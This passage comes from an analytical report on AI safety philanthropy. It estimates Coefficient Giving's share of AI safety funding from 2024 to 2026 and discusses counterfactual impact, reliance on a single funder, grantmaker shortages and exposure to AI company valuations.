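Epoch AI appears to list the $68 million grant in yearly instalments, since its entry for October 2026 is $22,732,096, almost exactly a third of that amount. Coefficient Giving would instead include all $68 million in its 2026 total.

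Epoch AI (2026) reported that it released more than a hundred publications in 2025 and that its audience more than doubled from the year before. The British government and the *International AI Safety Report* have cited its work. These are good signs that people use its data. Companies have little commercial reason to produce such data for the public.

### What would have happened without the money

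The funder's list of "wins" is selective. Coefficient Giving published it in October 2025, in an article meant to attract other donors, and included CSET, Redwood and Epoch AI but not the grants to OpenAI and MIRI. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes should make up for many failures. A single bad grant is therefore weak evidence about the whole programme, and so are a few good ones unless the failures are also counted.

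A larger problem is that nobody can observe what each organisation would have done without its grant. This uncertainty is probably smallest for Redwood, because few other donors were funding this kind of research when it began, and Berger's claim that it would not exist without the grant is plausible. Even then, its researchers might have done similar work at a university or an AI company. The money probably made less difference to OpenAI, which had other backers, while the board seat could have made more difference or none.

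Coefficient Giving could learn more from the 2025 request, since staff presumably turned down some projects nearly as good as those they funded. If it followed both groups for a few years, it could see how many rejected projects went ahead anyway and how their results compared with those of the funded projects.

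## Share of all AI safety funding

Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but less than half of all the money if the total includes AI companies and governments. A more exact share is hard to give because people disagree about which funders and activities to count in the total. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, according to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year was worth $10 million a year, which is more than that estimate for the whole field.

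### Conflicting answers for 2024

The most often repeated figure is 60%. Longterm Wiki gives it as Coefficient Giving's share of "external" funding (money from outside the AI companies) and uses it to argue that the field depends too heavily on one funder. The number probably comes from a table that McAleese compiled in January 2025, in which Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of the field's $111.2 million, or 57%. Longterm Wiki's own figures for 2024, about $50 million out of about $100 million, put the share at about half. Longterm Wiki also applies the 60% to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given over all years, although McAleese's table covers only one year.

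McAleese's total includes some non-philanthropic money: $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, for a programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded, and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. Without these, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 70%. He left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, because it was smaller and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Longview directed roughly $30 million in 2024. If none of that came from Open Philanthropy, adding it to his original total would lower the share to 45%.

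In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding for limiting climate change, which it put at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times McAleese's total.

| Open Philanthropy's 2024 amount | Field total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $63.6m (grants database) | $111.2m (McAleese's list) | 57% |
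| $168m (its own figure) | $215.6m (McAleese's list with $168m substituted) | 78% |
| $168m (its own figure) | $450–750m (climate comparison) | 22–37% |

The range in the bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that other philanthropists gave between $280 million and $580 million in 2024, whereas McAleese found less than $50 million from everyone else. Coefficient Giving either counted a much broader set of work or meant the ratio loosely. In the same article, it called its own and Good Ventures' part of AI safety philanthropy "a concentrated share", which is hard to reconcile with 22%.

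The 78% figure is probably too high, because the $168 million includes fieldbuilding that McAleese's narrower list may omit for other funders. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic funding at over 50% in December 2024. A share between half and three-quarters seems most likely for that year.

### 2025 and 2026

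The best source for later years is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, published by Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly. Adding up the columns of its November 2026 edition gives these totals.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
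| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| All others listed | $17m | $53m |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

Coefficient Giving's funding more than doubles, but its share falls because everyone else's giving grows more than fivefold. Much of that growth comes from Longview, the OpenAI Foundation (a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) and Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit that also funds work on AI welfare). The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of its money would fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety. Excluding the Foundation, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%.

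The 2025 share changes little under different assumptions. Excluding the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, and with it much of the capacity building, lowers the share to 67%. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million gives 69%. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, but it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, the share would be 69%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave 86% of its 2025 total to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but the other 14% is only about $5 million.

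Money that passes through two funders can be counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the 2022 budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, so McAleese subtracted its grants to that fund from his totals. The bulletin doesn't make this correction. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. But Manifund estimates, by extrapolating from running totals, that BlueDot's grants for 2026 will come to only about $11 million, so removing them would barely change the result.

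Some of Moskovitz's money is also counted under other funders. He is contributing $29 million to SFF's main 2026 round, alongside Tallinn, and he offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which outside evaluators recommend grants. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would raise the 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

The 2026 total is much less certain because it is based on plans. Manifund estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a statement in June that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November the Foundation had not published a list of these grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. If these three and Astralis gave only half the amounts in the table,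 Coefficient Giving's share would be about 65%.

Manifund has revised several of these estimates since August, when it expected $350 million from Longview, $30 million from SFF and $20 million from Lightcone Commons, and did not list Astralis. It calculated the Longview figure by doubling the increase in Longview's running total over the first half of the year. The revisions had little net effect on the shares, which were 72% for 2025 and 56% for 2026 in the August columns.

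Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that is more useful for looking up who funded an organisation than for calculating a funder's share of the total. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By November the total was $3.5 billion. The AI programme's roughly $1.2 billion since 2015 would be about a third of that, but the comparison is crude. Trace includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing, and it itemises only 9% of the $47 million it records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It also contains many animal welfare grants copied from Coefficient Giving's records.

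### Companies and governments

These totals leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend. McAleese made a rough estimate of company spending for 2023 by multiplying the number of safety researchers at four companies by about twice their salaries, to allow for benefits, offices and computing. He got $32 million, with a range of $19–54 million, but thought this was probably too low because companies use far more computing power than nonprofits. Longterm Wiki puts the leading companies' combined safety budgets at over $500 million, but shows no calculation.

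More recent announcements mostly cover particular projects, and none of the sums below is a company's or government's full safety budget. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists $10 million from Anthropic for work on AI's economic effects and up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute also has a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, but some of the contributors are already in the bulletin's table, so adding the whole fund would count them twice.

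Coefficient Giving's share would fall below half if companies and governments spent more than about $150 million on AI safety in 2026, and they have almost certainly passed that amount. It is less than five times McAleese's estimate of the companies' spending in 2023, when he put Anthropic's safety team at 10 to 40 people. The share would fall below a quarter if companies and governments spent over $2.1 billion, but the public figures are too incomplete to tell whether they do.

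### Dependence on one funder

When one organisation supplies most of the philanthropic money, a group it turns down may have few other sources of funding. Todd, who had just recommended grants for SFF, listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding by late 2024, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and the rationality community around the LessWrong forum. He also said that the Center for AI Safety and its political arm received no money from Open Philanthropy. SFF had given the two groups $2.7 million, and he thought they could use more.

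Open Philanthropy's staff did not necessarily share Good Ventures' view of these groups. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread started by Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of the organisation's AI grantmaking teams, wrote that Good Ventures had once accepted almost every staff recommendation. The lack of a grant therefore usually meant that staff preferred other projects, but the commenter said this inference no longer worked. The 99.5% funding rate for grants that staff conditionally approve is compatible with this, since staff have little reason to approve a grant that Good Ventures has already ruled out.

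Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. In its appeal to other donors, it wrote that it was very likely missing valuable projects and that they could correct its blind spots. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been independently supporting technical research while Coefficient Giving was slow to do so. It also said it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant. Coefficient Giving has a reason to be optimistic about this estimate, since it is recruiting donors. If the estimate is right, some of the best opportunities are short of money because of Good Ventures' restrictions and grantees' need for other donors.

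Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees don't want any single source to provide most of their budget. Coefficient Giving points out that each dollar they raise elsewhere can therefore let them accept about one more from Good Ventures, and it has sometimes offered formal matching. But diversifying is hard when one funder is so much larger than the rest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the research organisation's main supporters for 2025. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant was $28.7 million, which could be nearly all of the total, and CSET was launched with Open Philanthropy's money.

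Coefficient Giving has responded mainly by advising more donors and pointing some of them to Longview and other independent funds. Advice brings in new money and helps grantees that need their funding to come from a different donor, but it does less to correct blind spots if the same staff pick the grants. Moskovitz's contribution to SFF may do more to correct them, because SFF's evaluators choose where the money goes.

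### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has long said that it lacks people to investigate grants. Before the 2025 request for proposals, Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical grants, admitted that this work had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". He added that when staff looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and might direct over $100 million. He argued that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

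A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for SFF said this seemed inconsistent with what he had seen. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the training programme MATS. SFF hires people for a month or two to evaluate such groups, and they direct millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this approach works, and said that if it doesn't work, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

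Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups, but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might be waiting for money from other donors, or its next project might be worthwhile but below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff had no time to look again, or it might still be in the queue. He said he sometimes knew things about SFF's grantees that made him less keen on them. He expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and finding founders for new organisations.

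Only the queue and the lack of time for another look are staffing problems. An organisation that wants other donors would still want them if Coefficient Giving hired twenty more people. The temporary evaluators the commenter suggests might shorten the queue, since renewing support for a known group takes less work than creating a new one. Muehlhauser's best reply is that quick evaluators can miss private information, but outsiders cannot check how often that information would change a decision.

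Commitments jumped after Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals, which suggests that procedure was also part of the problem. By mid-October 2026, a month after Oehlsen had named staff time as the main limit, its careers page listed no open roles. It may have filled its open posts, or it may have lacked managers for more junior staff, a constraint Muehlhauser had mentioned.

### Dependence on AI company valuations

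In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending needed to give away its founders' fortune in their lifetimes. Large further growth in funding would therefore have to come mainly from other donors, and much of the next increase may come from shares in AI companies.

When Smith interviewed Berger in late August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that this would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that spending a tenth of it each year would mean roughly $40 billion annually for all causes, more than 20 times the bulletin's 2026 total for AI safety. He had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors will each decide individually.

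AI safety has already lost one donor whose money depended on a single company. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022, according to McAleese. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. A grantee that hires staff with funding that depends on one company's share price takes a similar risk, although Anthropic and OpenAI are very different businesses from FTX. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion for AI resilience and other causes also carries this risk, because the Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI.

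Donors who own AI shares may also hesitate to fund policies that would lower the companies' value. Astralis avoids this by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, and expect these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. By default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which then bears the risk that the shares lose value, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they support. This does not cover shares that other donors own, so Coefficient Giving could still come to depend on Anthropic's value if Anthropic's staff became major donors. For now, a fall in AI share prices would probably increase Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders would have less to give, whereas Moskovitz's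 fortune came from Facebook and the software company Asana.
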